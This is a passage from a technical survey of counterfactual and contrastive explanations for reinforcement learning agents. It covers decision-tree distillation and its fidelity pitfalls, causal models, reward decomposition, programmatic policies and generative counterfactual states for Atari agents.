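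The original network played Pong from images, but the tree received the positions and motion of the ball and paddle as numbers. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes matched the network's perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes.

Bastani and colleagues wanted a policy they could verify. One of their tests measured the distance from a given state to the nearest state in which the agent would act differently, which is the size of the smallest counterfactual. This took under three seconds with the tree for each of five states. They also trained a network on the same kind of numerical inputs and ran an exact solver on it. The solver took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

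The distance was quick to measure, but it is a property of the tree, which can behave differently from the network even when both play perfectly in ordinary tests. In a toy version of Pong, verification showed that the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not make this mistake, so a counterfactual from the tree could have explained an error that the network did not make.

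### "Why?", "why not?" and "when?"

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) uses decision trees to answer questions from people with no training in reinforcement learning. Its system, PolicyExplainer, lists each of the agent's states with the policy's action in that state, and trains a tree on the list. Each state consists of features a person can understand.

When a user asks why the agent takes an action, the system follows the state's path through the tree and reports the tests along it, merging repeated tests of the same feature into a range. When the user asks why the agent doesn't take another action, the system finds the nearest state on the list in which the agent would take that action and shows the rules for both states together. When the user asks when the agent takes an action, the system finds the leaves that give that action and reports the rules for the three that cover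 the most states.

The why-not answer uses the tree only for the conditions that describe the counterfactual state. The state itself comes from the list of the agent's own decisions, so it is valid for the agent whatever the tree predicts.

They demonstrated the system on three agents, each trained with a different algorithm.

| Domain | Task | Learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | Take a passenger to a destination on a 5 × 5 grid | Model-based: estimate the effects of every action, then compute the best policy |
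| StackBot | Carry two boxes to a goal on a 4 × 4 grid | Approximate Q-learning, with a weighted sum of features |
| HIV treatment | Choose among four drug options, given six measurements of a patient | Q-learning with a neural network |

StackBot shows how a why-not question can help. The robot could carry two boxes at once but had learned to carry only one. In one case study, a user asks why it moved east instead of picking up the second box. The two rules show that it moves on when it has room for one more box and picks up a box only when it has room for two, so it never picks up a box while holding another.

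The trees had a fidelity of at least 99 per cent in all three domains. Mishra and colleagues deliberately let them overfit, since a tree trained on every state never has to handle a new one. This is reasonable for Taxi and StackBot, where one can list all the states. The measurements in the HIV domain are continuous, so the researchers kept only the 568 most important states the agent had encountered. High fidelity on those states doesn't show that the tree matches the network for patients whose measurements fall between them, and the nearest state on the list may not be the nearest one possible.

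Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier system that explained in text. For each question about the Taxi agent, they said when they thought they had understood the answer. All ten rated PolicyExplainer's explanations 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding and preferred them to the text, which some gave up trying to follow. Three HIV researchers also found the system easy to use, and one highlighted the why-not questions as a prompt to consider other possibilities. But the students' ratings measured how well they felt they understood, not whether they could predict what the agent would do. PolicyExplainer also used diagrams while the earlier system used long sentences, so the study provides little evidence about distillation itself.

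Mishra and colleagues excluded games in which the agent sees only pixels. They considered it an open problem to learn features from pixels that people can interpret and that still capture how the game works. Their HIV agent was also a neural network, but its hidden layers caused no difficulty because its inputs already had names.

### Giving the copy better inputs

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, dealt with pixels by giving the copy different inputs from the original. Their agents drove on a simulated highway or roundabout, or played Pong. The original network, or teacher, received the last four images of the scene. The copy, or student, received 24 numbers for driving, such as the positions and speeds of the vehicles, and 16 numbers for Pong.

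The student is another neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units, not a decision tree, and its weights are no more readable than the teacher's. The policy was distilled because a gradient search over images tends to produce speckle, while a search over positions and speeds produces changes a person can describe.

The method first trains the student to match the teacher's preferences among the possible actions. It then uses Wachter's search to find a small change to the student's inputs that makes it choose the foil. It redraws the changed scene as images and runs the teacher on them. The counterfactual counts as valid only if the teacher also switches to the foil. In one example, the agent speeds up on the highway, and the question is why it doesn't move into the left lane. The counterfactual is a scene in which the car ahead is closer.

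Between 60.6 and 97.4 per cent of the counterfactuals were valid across three training algorithms and the three tasks. The roundabout results show why the final check is necessary. Students of one teacher on that task earned between 97 and 99 per cent of its average reward, but only 68 per cent of the counterfactuals for that teacher were valid. The student may not have caused all the failures, because the search can also stop before it reaches the foil. Lowering λ, the penalty for missing the foil, from 0.99 to 0.1 reduced validity for one highway agent from 97 to 22 per cent.

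Samadi and colleagues say their method guarantees plausible scenes. It avoids errors such as a second paddle, which the generator-based methods they tested sometimes drew. But the loss they minimise doesn't require a car to stay on the road or keep clear of other cars. The method also needs a simulator that can describe each scene as images and as a list of objects, and can redraw the images when the list changes. An engineer with only a car's camera footage has neither the list nor a way to redraw the scene.

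### Copying only the neighbourhood

A surrogate doesn't have to imitate a network everywhere. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) proposed LORE, which trains a new tree for each decision. They assumed that the boundary between two outputs may be very complicated overall but simple near any one input.

LORE starts with many copies of the applicant's record, then mixes and alters them at random over ten generations. It favours records close to the original that get the same decision from the black box in one half of the collection, and the opposite decision in the other half. It then trains a small decision tree on all of them. In the paper's example, the tree rejects a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. It would approve her if her income were above 900 or if she had a different kind of job. LORE returns both answers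 because each changes only one condition, and it discards two alternatives that would each require changing two conditions.

These trees are smaller than a single tree for the whole dataset, and they match the black box more often on the cases they explain. On records of criminal defendants, the local trees had an average depth of 4.7 and gave the same decision as the black box for about 94 per cent of the people. A single tree of depth 12 did so for about 90 per cent.

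But a local tree can also miss the boundary. State and colleagues trained local trees on German credit data and measured an average fidelity of 95 per cent, yet the trees produced counterfactuals for only 65 per cent of the people. When every record generated near an applicant gets the same decision, a tree that always gives that decision has perfect fidelity but contains no counterfactual.

### Why a faithful copy can give wrong answers

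Suppose a bank's network approves anyone with an income of at least £40,000, and the tree's threshold is £38,000. If 2 per cent of applicants earn between £38,000 and £40,000, the tree's fidelity is 98 per cent.

An applicant who earns 3.0 asks why the bank refused her. The smallest change that would lead the tree to approve her is an income of 3.8, but the network would still refuse her at that income. Everyone who earns less than 3.8 gets the same wrong answer. The tree gives no counterfactual for people between the thresholds, since it already classifies them as approved. So every minimal counterfactual from the tree is wrong, even though the tree classifies 98 per cent of applicants correctly.

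This happens because fidelity is an average over typical inputs, while a minimal counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary, where the two models are most likely to differ. A more accurate tree would not necessarily help. If the tree's threshold were 3.99, its fidelity might be 99.9 per cent and every answer would still fail. With a threshold of 4.2, every answer would be valid but would require £2,000 more than necessary.

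*Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) warns that a surrogate with 99 per cent fidelity is still misleading for one prediction in a hundred. The danger is greater for counterfactuals. Guidotti and colleagues report an average fidelity of 0.993 for LORE's local trees across all their datasets and black boxes. But when they ran the black boxes on the trees' counterfactual inputs, the trees and black boxes agreed in only 58.8 per cent of cases. We would expect roughly this rate if the tree's boundary fell short of the true one about as often as it overshot.

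Trees are prone to such errors because each test usually involves one feature, so their boundaries are made of steps. Under the loan formula, the income an applicant needs falls steadily from 4.5 after one year in the job to 3.5 after three. A tree might use a single threshold of 4.0 for everyone in that range, which would be too low for someone with one year and too high for someone with three. Splitting the range into two equal parts would halve the largest error but add another leaf, and a tree that copies a network with many inputs may need such splits along all of them.

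### Checking the answer against the network

The obvious remedy is to run the network on each counterfactual before giving it out. This takes one query per counterfactual and detects every invalid one. Samadi and colleagues do this, and State and colleagues also estimate how much of the region described by a counterfactual rule gets the other output from the black box.

A failed check does not show which change would work, though. In the income example, raising 3.8 by 0.1 at a time reaches 4.0 in two more queries, but with fifty inputs it is unclear which one to raise. One option is to add the failed input to the training data with the network's output, train the tree again, and repeat. This is the same idea as DAGGER. It should improve the tree near the boundary, but each round requires more queries and a new tree. Even a valid answer may not be the nearest one, because the check does not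 test smaller changes that the tree overlooked.

Anyone who can make enough queries might as well search the network directly. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a valid counterfactual found on the network itself has full fidelity by construction. Direct search can also be fast, as DiCE was on small tabular networks. A tree adds a general rule, such as "any income above £40,000", whereas a direct search usually gives one example.

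Using the network's internal structure might make distillation faster. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that does this to distil networks into trees in polynomial time, faster than known methods for learning trees from data or queries. The algorithm assumes that the network already represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple, linear form.

### How large a faithful tree has to be

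A large enough tree can always match a network on a finite set of inputs. *LIMEtree* (2020) shows that one leaf for every possible input guarantees perfect fidelity. With 20 yes-or-no features, that would be about a million leaves.

Smaller trees usually lose some fidelity. State and colleagues distilled an ensemble of trees that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 a year. Increasing the surrogate's depth from three to five raised fidelity from 92.1 to 94.8 per cent, but also raised the average number of counterfactual rules per person from about 4 to 14. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a similar trade-off for a soft tree that imitated an agent in a Mario game. Deeper trees earned more reward but were harder to follow, and the tree never matched the network.

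More recent work has distilled larger agents, with mixed results. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) distilled ten deep agents into trees with a maximum size of 1,024. The table shows five of them. Half-Cheetah and Walker are simulated robots that learn to run or walk.

| Task | Network's average reward | Tree's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
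| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| Half-Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees matched the networks on simple tasks but lost about half the reward on the two walking robots. A larger tree can do better. VIPER's tree for a weaker Half-Cheetah agent kept 96 per cent of the network's reward, but it had 9,757 nodes. Reward is also an imperfect measure of how closely a tree copies its network. The lunar lander tree earned more reward than its network, which suggests that it flew differently, so its counterfactuals might explain its own decisions rather than the network's.

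*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copied a group of cooperating agents, each with 50 inputs, into decision trees. The trees had about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Nobody could take in a whole tree of that size, but a why-not answer needs only two of its paths, each with at most 20 tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction for VIPER, noting that one can always trace the rules behind an action, but a person could not work through a deep tree unaided to predict what it will do.

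Small trees can also be unreadable. *ReShap* (2026) distilled agents that play Atari games into trees that test 16 features extracted from the screen by a neural network. These features have numbers instead of names, so a counterfactual would be that the agent would have moved left if feature 7 had been lower. The paper's trees for a lunar lander test position, speed and angle, and are easy to read. *ReShap* also prints only the top three levels of its trees to make them legible, but reports fidelity for the full trees. A reader who took a counterfactual from the printed version would not know how often that version matches the agent.

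### Why keep the network?

Rudin objects that if a simple copy were completely faithful, nobody would need the original network. The bank could use the tree to make its decisions, and every counterfactual taken from the tree would then be correct.

Some of this work replaces the network with the simpler copy. Frosst and Hinton propose using the soft tree when explanations are essential, although it is somewhat less accurate. Bastani and colleagues also intended their trees to control the agent. In both cases, the network helps train a better tree than the data alone would, but it no longer makes the decisions. This seems to me the best use of distillation when a small tree performs well enough. If the tree performs much worse than the network, as it did for the walking robots, it is a poor replacement and a doubtful source of explanations.

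The objection is weaker when the copy could not replace the network. A LORE tree is reliable only near one applicant, so a bank could not use it for everyone. Samadi and colleagues' student driving model needs the exact position and speed of every nearby car, which a vehicle that steers by camera doesn't have. In such cases the original network still makes the decisions, and each counterfactual still has to be checked against it.

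## Agents that could be explained because they were simple or readable

The student model that explained a driving agent needed a simulator to supply the position and speed of every car. Much of the early work on explaining agents relied on similar advantages. In a small reinforcement learning problem, the state variables have names, and the estimated future reward of each action fits in a table or a short formula. Researchers often also have a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each possible result of an action. A deep agent usually lacks these advantages. Its inputs may be pixels, its hidden layers compute the estimates, and most training methods are "model-free", meaning they improve the policy without learning to predict the results of each action.

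### Why not go left?

Suppose a robot moves on a 3 × 3 grid with a pillar on the middle square. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, and its charger is in the middle of the left column. If it goes left, it can reach the charger in two moves through the bottom left corner. But that corner is wet, and one time in five a robot leaving it slides down a stairwell. If it goes right, it avoids the corner but needs six moves to get around the pillar. The robot loses 1 point for each move, gains 10 for reaching the charger and loses 30 for falling.

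| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 2 | 6 |
| Chance of reaching the charger | 80% | 100% |
| Chance of falling | 20% | 0% |
| Expected total reward | −2 + 8 − 6 = 0 | −6 + 10 = 4 |

The robot goes right, and a user asks why it didn't go left. The answer is that going left would have saved four moves but carried a one-in-five chance of falling down the stairwell.

This answer requires the probability of slipping and names for the squares. A Q-learning agent could learn to go right without having either. Its table would hold the values 0 and 4 for the two actions, each combining the moves, the charger and the falls into a single total. A person could read the whole table and still not know why right is better. The agent lacks a model of the environment, even though its table is not a black box in any of the usual senses.

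The answer also differs from a counterfactual explanation, which would change the state rather than the action, for example by making the corner drier. If the chance of slipping is p, going left is worth 8 − 40p, which is more than 4 when p is below 10 per cent. But the robot could respond to a drier corner without being retrained only if its state included how wet the corner was.

### Comparing two futures

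van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turned this kind of comparison into a general method. Their example is a larger grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why the agent moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it hits a wall and then up.

The method first turns the user's alternative into a complete policy. It adds a bonus to the agent's estimated value for each action the user named:

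Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t is the agent's own estimate for action a in state s, Q_I is the bonus, and the foil policy picks actions by their total, Q_f. The rewards used to train the bonus are multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how far the user's suggestion reaches. This factor falls to 37 per cent at a distance of σ and to under 2 per cent at 2σ, so the simulated agent follows the suggestion at first and then gradually returns to its usual behaviour. Simply forcing it to carry out the user's actions would not show how it would normally act afterwards.

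The method then simulates both policies with a model of the environment. If researchers don't have one, they can train a separate model to predict the next state. Classifiers translate each simulated state into statements such as "next to a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under one policy but not the other.

Van der Waa and colleagues give two options for comparing policies. The first is to compare only the most likely future under each policy, which can be misleading. In the robot example, the most likely result of going left is reaching the charger in two moves, so the comparison would leave out the stairwell and make going right look like a mistake. The second is to keep the whole range of possible futures with their probabilities, which avoids this problem but gives the user more to take in.

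Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who preferred explanations that covered the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information. They note that the reason for a single move may have been obvious on such a simple grid. The survey asked which explanations people found most helpful, but did not test whether they could predict the agent's behaviour. Contrast may also help less than researchers often assume. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differed from a policy that people already knew. The complete descriptions generally worked better when they were the same length or shorter, and no worse when they were longer.

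A standard deep agent lacks the named statements and the model of the environment, but neither has to come from inside its network. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) learns the expected outcomes at each future step directly, both for actions the agent would take and for ones it would not, which allows the same comparison between actions.

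### A causal graph of the game

A list of consequences doesn't show how one leads to another. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues added these links with an action influence model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each arrow is labeled with the action that makes the influence happen, and an equation for each combination of variable and action estimates the size of the effect.

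Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The graph has four actions: build a supply depot, build a barracks, train units and attack. Its nine variables, as listed in the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks; the enemy's location; the number, health and location of the agent's units; and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. When the agent trains units, for instance, the number of units depends on how many depots and barracks it has.

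Suppose the agent has one supply depot and two barracks. It builds another depot, and a user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The method constructs the answer as follows:

1. It follows the arrows from the chosen action to the goal. A new depot raises the number of depots, which allows more units, which destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.
2. It does the same for the foil. A new barracks also allows more units, which lead to the same goal.
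3. It uses the equations to estimate the state in which building a barracks would be the best choice. In the paper's example, that state has three depots and is otherwise the same.
4. It compares the two states and keeps only what differs, which is one depot against three.
5. It puts the result into a sentence. The agent built a depot because having more depots is more desirable, given the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

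The fourth step comes close to the counterfactual explanation that the agent would have built a barracks if it had already had three depots. But the final sentence leaves out both numbers, so the user never learns this.

Madumal and colleagues learned the equations from the agent's experience during training, but a person had to draw the graph. They say that a policy alone can't answer such questions, because the answer concerns events that did not happen. They tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action in six environments. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9 per cent for a two-legged walking robot, whose movements vary continuously.

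They also tested the explanations on 120 people in four groups of 30. Participants watched clips of the game, asked "why" and "why not" questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction scored 2 points, "I don't know" scored 1, and a wrong prediction scored 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with finer detail | 10.20 |
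| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People who saw no explanation scored little better than the 8 they would have got by answering "I don't know" every time. The ordinary causal explanations gave a statistically significant improvement over both baselines, but did not significantly increase participants' trust in the agent or their ratings of how well they understood it.

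### Adding the agent's next action

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this method's equations describe the game, so they can explain why an action would be sensible but not why the agent chose it. The agent could have had an entirely different reason.

The paper combines the causal graph with a small decision tree trained to imitate the agent. Suppose the agent now has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user again asks why it didn't build a barracks. The tree's path to "build a depot" includes the tests "no more than five units" and "more than two barracks". The method starts with the last test and moves the value just past its threshold, from 3 barracks to 1.99. The tree's output changes to "build a barracks". The method then confirms that the number of barracks is part of the causal chain for the foil, and contrasts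 the two values. Since barracks come in whole numbers, the explanation means that the tree's output would have been "build a barracks" if the agent had two or fewer.

The method also predicts which later action the present one makes possible. In an earlier study for the same paper, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour, and many referred to future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack. The method uses a small recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to predict this later or "distal" action. The explanation can then add that the agent is training soldiers in order to attack.

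The tree chose the same action as the StarCraft II agent 97.4 per cent of the time, but only 68.0 per cent of the time for the walking robot. These figures measure agreement during the agent's ordinary behaviour, so they don't establish that the agent would have built a barracks if it had had fewer. A distilled tree is most likely to be wrong at such thresholds.

In a study with 90 people, the new distal explanations clearly improved on the earlier causal ones in only one of three scenarios. Participants in that scenario chose actions to help the agent build something, and they chose correctly 81 per cent of the time with distal explanations, 50 per cent with causal explanations and 46 per cent with none. This makes sense, because a person who wants to help needs to know what the agent will do next. In a rescue task, where participants only predicted the agent's actions, the scores were 80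 and 71 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The researchers drew all the graphs by hand and acknowledge that this may become infeasible in larger environments. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data instead, and also handles continuous actions. But someone still has to specify the environment's variables, which the graph connects. For an agent that sees only pixels, specifying those variables may be harder than learning the graph.

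### Splitting the reward

In the robot example, the values 0 and 4 explained little because each combined three kinds of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the kinds separate. The agent learns one value for each type of reward, and the total value of an action is their sum:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. To explain the choice, one subtracts the foil's value from the chosen action's value for each type.

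| Type of reward | Left | Right | Advantage of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | −2 | −6 | −4 |
| Charger | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Stairwell | −6 | 0 | +6 |
| Total | 0 | 4 | +4 |

With many types of reward, this list would be too long to be useful. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the disadvantages add up to 4, and avoiding the stairwell alone contributes 6, so the charger can be left out. The explanation is then that avoiding the stairwell matters more than the extra moves.

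The separate values are only meaningful if they all describe the same future behaviour. An earlier method, designed to speed up learning, trained each value as if its reward were the only one. In a grid with gold and treasure, this produced an agent that stopped next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Each estimate was calculated as if the agent would later collect that particular item. Taking the treasure would have ended the game and lost the gold, so the agent kept delaying this. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every value on the assumption that the agent will next take the action with the highest total. They prove that, when the values are stored in a table, this converges to the best policy and the correct separate values.

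They also applied the method to neural networks. One network learned to land a simulated spacecraft, and its separate values showed that the danger of crashing hardly affected its decisions. Its decisions depended almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as penalties for high speed and for distance from the landing pad. A designer who saw only the totals would probably have missed this.

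Because these values are the agent's own estimates, they can also reveal its errors. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that played a simple strategy game and used a separate neural network to estimate each of six types of reward. The agent often predicted large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. This happened because the training method included the agent's random exploratory moves in the estimates, and some of those moves hit friendly forts. Eight of 124 people without training in AI noticed the problem, and all eight had seen charts of the separate values.

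The charts did less to improve people's general understanding. When participants described how the agent worked, only those who saw both the charts and maps of which parts of the input mattered did significantly better than those who saw neither. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that later research has often combined the two ideas or paired separate rewards with other kinds of explanation.

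Of these methods, reward decomposition is the easiest to apply to deep networks. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the separate values can share most of a network's lower layers. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) gave the value network one output per type of reward and tested it on eight tasks with continuous actions. A simple version performed significantly worse than the standard algorithm. The drop in performance disappeared once they balanced the training of the outputs and corrected how the algorithm chose between two sets of estimates.

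Explaining an agent this way requires a reward that someone has split into meaningful types, normally before training begins. All eight tasks already had rewards of this form. A reward given only for winning a game has no such types to separate. If an agent was trained on a single total, one could train new networks to predict each type of reward under its existing policy, but the agent would not have used those estimates to choose its actions.

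### Policies written as programs

A more direct approach is to make the policy itself readable. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) trains agents whose policies are short computer programs. A person first writes a "sketch", which limits the form the program can take. The method then trains an ordinary deep agent and searches for a program of that form that imitates the agent. The method gathers its training examples as DAGGER does.

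They tested this on a car-racing simulator with readings from 29 sensors. The resulting program for acceleration uses only two of them, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale, and otherwise for 0.40. It then calculates

3.97 × (target − current speed) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (previous speed − current speed).

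Suppose the engine speed has stayed at 0.42 and the car is away from the centre line. The gap is −0.02 and the output is about −0.08. If a user asks why the car didn't accelerate, one can move the car to the centre line in the program and recalculate. The target would then have been 0.44 and the output about +0.08. This is a complete counterfactual explanation, and it describes the policy that drives the car rather than a copy of it.

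The program was slower than the deep agent. It took 61.6 seconds a lap on the easier of two tracks, compared with the deep agent's 54.3, and 2 minutes 39 seconds on the harder one, compared with 1 minute 50. But it finished on all four tracks it had not seen in training, while the deep agent crashed on every one. Readability may not have caused this advantage, since the program also steered more smoothly and depended on fewer sensors.

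The deep agent was still necessary. Without one to imitate, the search produced a program that took over two minutes a lap on the easier track, and in 12 hours it found none that could finish the harder one. The method also depended on named sensors and on a sketch based on a standard design for engine controllers. Verma and colleagues left images and other perceptual inputs to future work.

### Is the black box necessary?

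If a short program can drive well enough, there is less reason to use a network and then try to explain it. Rudin makes this case for high-stakes decisions in general. She disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity, arguing that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A 22-year-old with two previous offences can see from the rules that the prediction would have been different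 with one fewer offence or at age 24.

Rudin also doubts that counterfactual explanations of black boxes are sufficient. An applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, but the smallest change can differ from person to person. Such an explanation also doesn't tell a judge or loan officer how to account for facts that the model never received. COMPAS, for example, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime. Some judges may not know this, though they could see it if the model were open.

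Simple models can take considerable work to find. The algorithm behind the three rules minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. This optimization problem is computationally hard in general, though the algorithm solved the Florida case in under a minute. Rudin considers the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, and interpretability can also improve accuracy. On a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and correcting the data improved accuracy much more.

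The usual objection is that interpretable models work for criminal records and loan applications but not for photographs or ordinary language. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but maintains that some forms of it need not reduce accuracy. She suggests that models for complex domains could reason from earlier cases. A user could then compare a new image with those cases, but would not have a short list of rules.

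In 2026, researchers distilled deep agents into decision trees that could replace the networks on simple tasks but not on walking robots. For Atari games, the trees' rules were readable, but the features they tested had no names. Language poses a similar problem. A rule about individual words misses much of what a sentence means, and no short set of rules can do what a modern language model does.

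Rudin's policy proposal allows for this, since it would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Courts would have to stop using COMPAS if the Florida result held elsewhere, but a system that reads medical scans could stay in use until someone built an interpretable model that performed as well.

### Opaque agents or unknown environments?

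Gajcin and Dusparic classify both outcome comparison and action influence models as "model-agnostic", meaning they can explain any kind of agent. Several of the agents that Madumal and colleagues explained had learned with deep networks. The method worked even though those networks were opaque, because it obtained its causes and effects from the environment. By contrast, the robot's table of values was readable but did not show why going left was worse.

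So the main obstacle to answering questions about what would have happened was the lack of a model of the environment. With an accurate simulator, one can make even the largest network take the other action and see what follows. If the agent works from images, a user can watch the two futures side by side without anyone having to name variables. This is much harder for a robot in a real building, where nobody can return to the same moment and try again.

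Comparing outcomes doesn't always show why an agent made its choice. Suppose a deep network controls the robot on the grid, and the charger was always on the right during training. The network has learned to go right and has learned nothing about wet floors. A comparison of outcomes would still give the stairwell as the reason for not going left. The danger is real, but it played no part in the robot's choice. To find the error, someone would have to dry the corner, run the robot again and see that it still goes right.

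## Explaining deep reinforcement learning agents directly

A counterfactual state is a state close to the real one in which the agent chooses a different action. If the robot on the grid goes left once someone has dried the corner, the grid with a dry corner is a counterfactual state. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) give an example from Pac-Man in *GANterfactual-RL*. The agent goes left, although the shortest way to a pill in the top right corner is to go right. It may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the shorter route. In the counterfactual state the ghost is gone and the agent goes right, which suggests that the ghost was the reason.

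A counterfactual state, in which the agent would choose a different action, is harder to find than the higher income that would get a loan applicant approved. The input is an image, so a search that isn't constrained to realistic images returns noise, and the network's output is one action in a longer sequence.

### What an agent adds to the difficulty

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the second problem with an agent that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour. Some squares are icy, and stepping on one occasionally brings a large penalty. Suppose a user asks why the agent moved right. One answer is that it picked up the blue key earlier, another is that the blue lock is in that direction, and a third is that it puts speed before safety and so accepts the risk of crossing ice. All three may be true, but a changed picture of the grid could hardly convey the third.

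A counterfactual explanation of an agent's behavior can change what the agent perceives, its goal, its priorities among several objectives, whether an unexpected event occurs, or the social or legal expectations it has to meet. The foil, which is the alternative compared with what the agent did, can also be a whole plan instead of one action. For example, a passenger whose driverless taxi makes a detour needs to know that it is collecting someone else, and is unlikely to ask about a small turn of the steering wheel.

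This is less of an obstacle than it seems for many deep agents. A network without memory picks its action from the current input alone, so an earlier event can affect the action only if its effects show up in that input. If the agent is carrying the blue key, the state includes the key, and a search for counterfactuals can change its colour. Priorities are harder to change, because designers often set them through the reward during training. The trained network may have no setting for "safety before speed" to adjust, so finding out what a more cautious agent would have done may require training one. A counterfactual state can correctly describe when the network would act differently without explaining the purpose of its action.

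Two states can also look similar when one is hard or impossible to reach from the other. Gajcin and Dusparic took a chess position and used a method designed for ordinary classifiers to find a similar one in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. No legal sequence of moves led from one position to the other. Even when a state can be reached, chance events may change it before someone gets there.

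An unreachable position doesn't help a player who wants to know how to make the move possible, but like an impossible loan application, it can still show an engineer what the network responds to.

### Highlighting parts of the screen

The most common way to explain a single decision by an agent that plays a game from pixels is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that influenced the action most. One technique blurs each small patch of the screen in turn and measures how much the agent's output changes. Gajcin and Dusparic describe how Greydanus and colleagues used this technique on an agent that kept failing to avoid the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. The map showed that the agent was not attending to the ghosts.

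A saliency map can show that a ghost mattered without showing what change to the ghost would have led to another action. People tend to guess that change themselves, and they may guess wrong. Olson and colleagues report that Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) tested saliency maps by reasoning about how the agent would behave if the game were different. They found that the maps alone could lead people to false conclusions, and that people should not treat them as explanations of an agent's behaviour. A 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues had already found that some techniques produced the same maps after the researchers randomised the network's weights, so those maps could not have depended on what the network had learned.

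### Drawing a counterfactual state

In *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), Olson, Neal and colleagues introduced the first method for generating counterfactual states for deep agents, which they extended in 2021. Searching over pixels had produced "snow", so they searched inside the agent's network instead.

Olson and colleagues' agent receives the last four frames of an Atari game, reduced to 80 by 80 grey pixels. Several layers turn these into a list of 256 numbers, z, and a final layer turns z into a probability for each action. Olson and colleagues split the network at z. The first part, A, computes z = A(s) from the state s, and the second part, π, computes the probabilities π(z). A change to z that makes the foil more likely is easy to find because only one simple layer follows z. But another network has to turn the changed z back into an image.

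An encoder, E, compresses the current frame into 16 numbers. A generator, G, redraws the frame from those numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The plan is to change the probabilities and have G draw a matching frame. But when E and G were trained only to reproduce frames, G ignored the probabilities, because the 16 numbers already contained all the information needed to redraw the frame.

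To prevent this, they made the encoder "action-invariant", which means that its 16 numbers should reveal nothing about the action. A third network, the discriminator, tries to guess the agent's action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while training pushes the encoder to make the guess as uncertain as possible. The measure of uncertainty is the entropy

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

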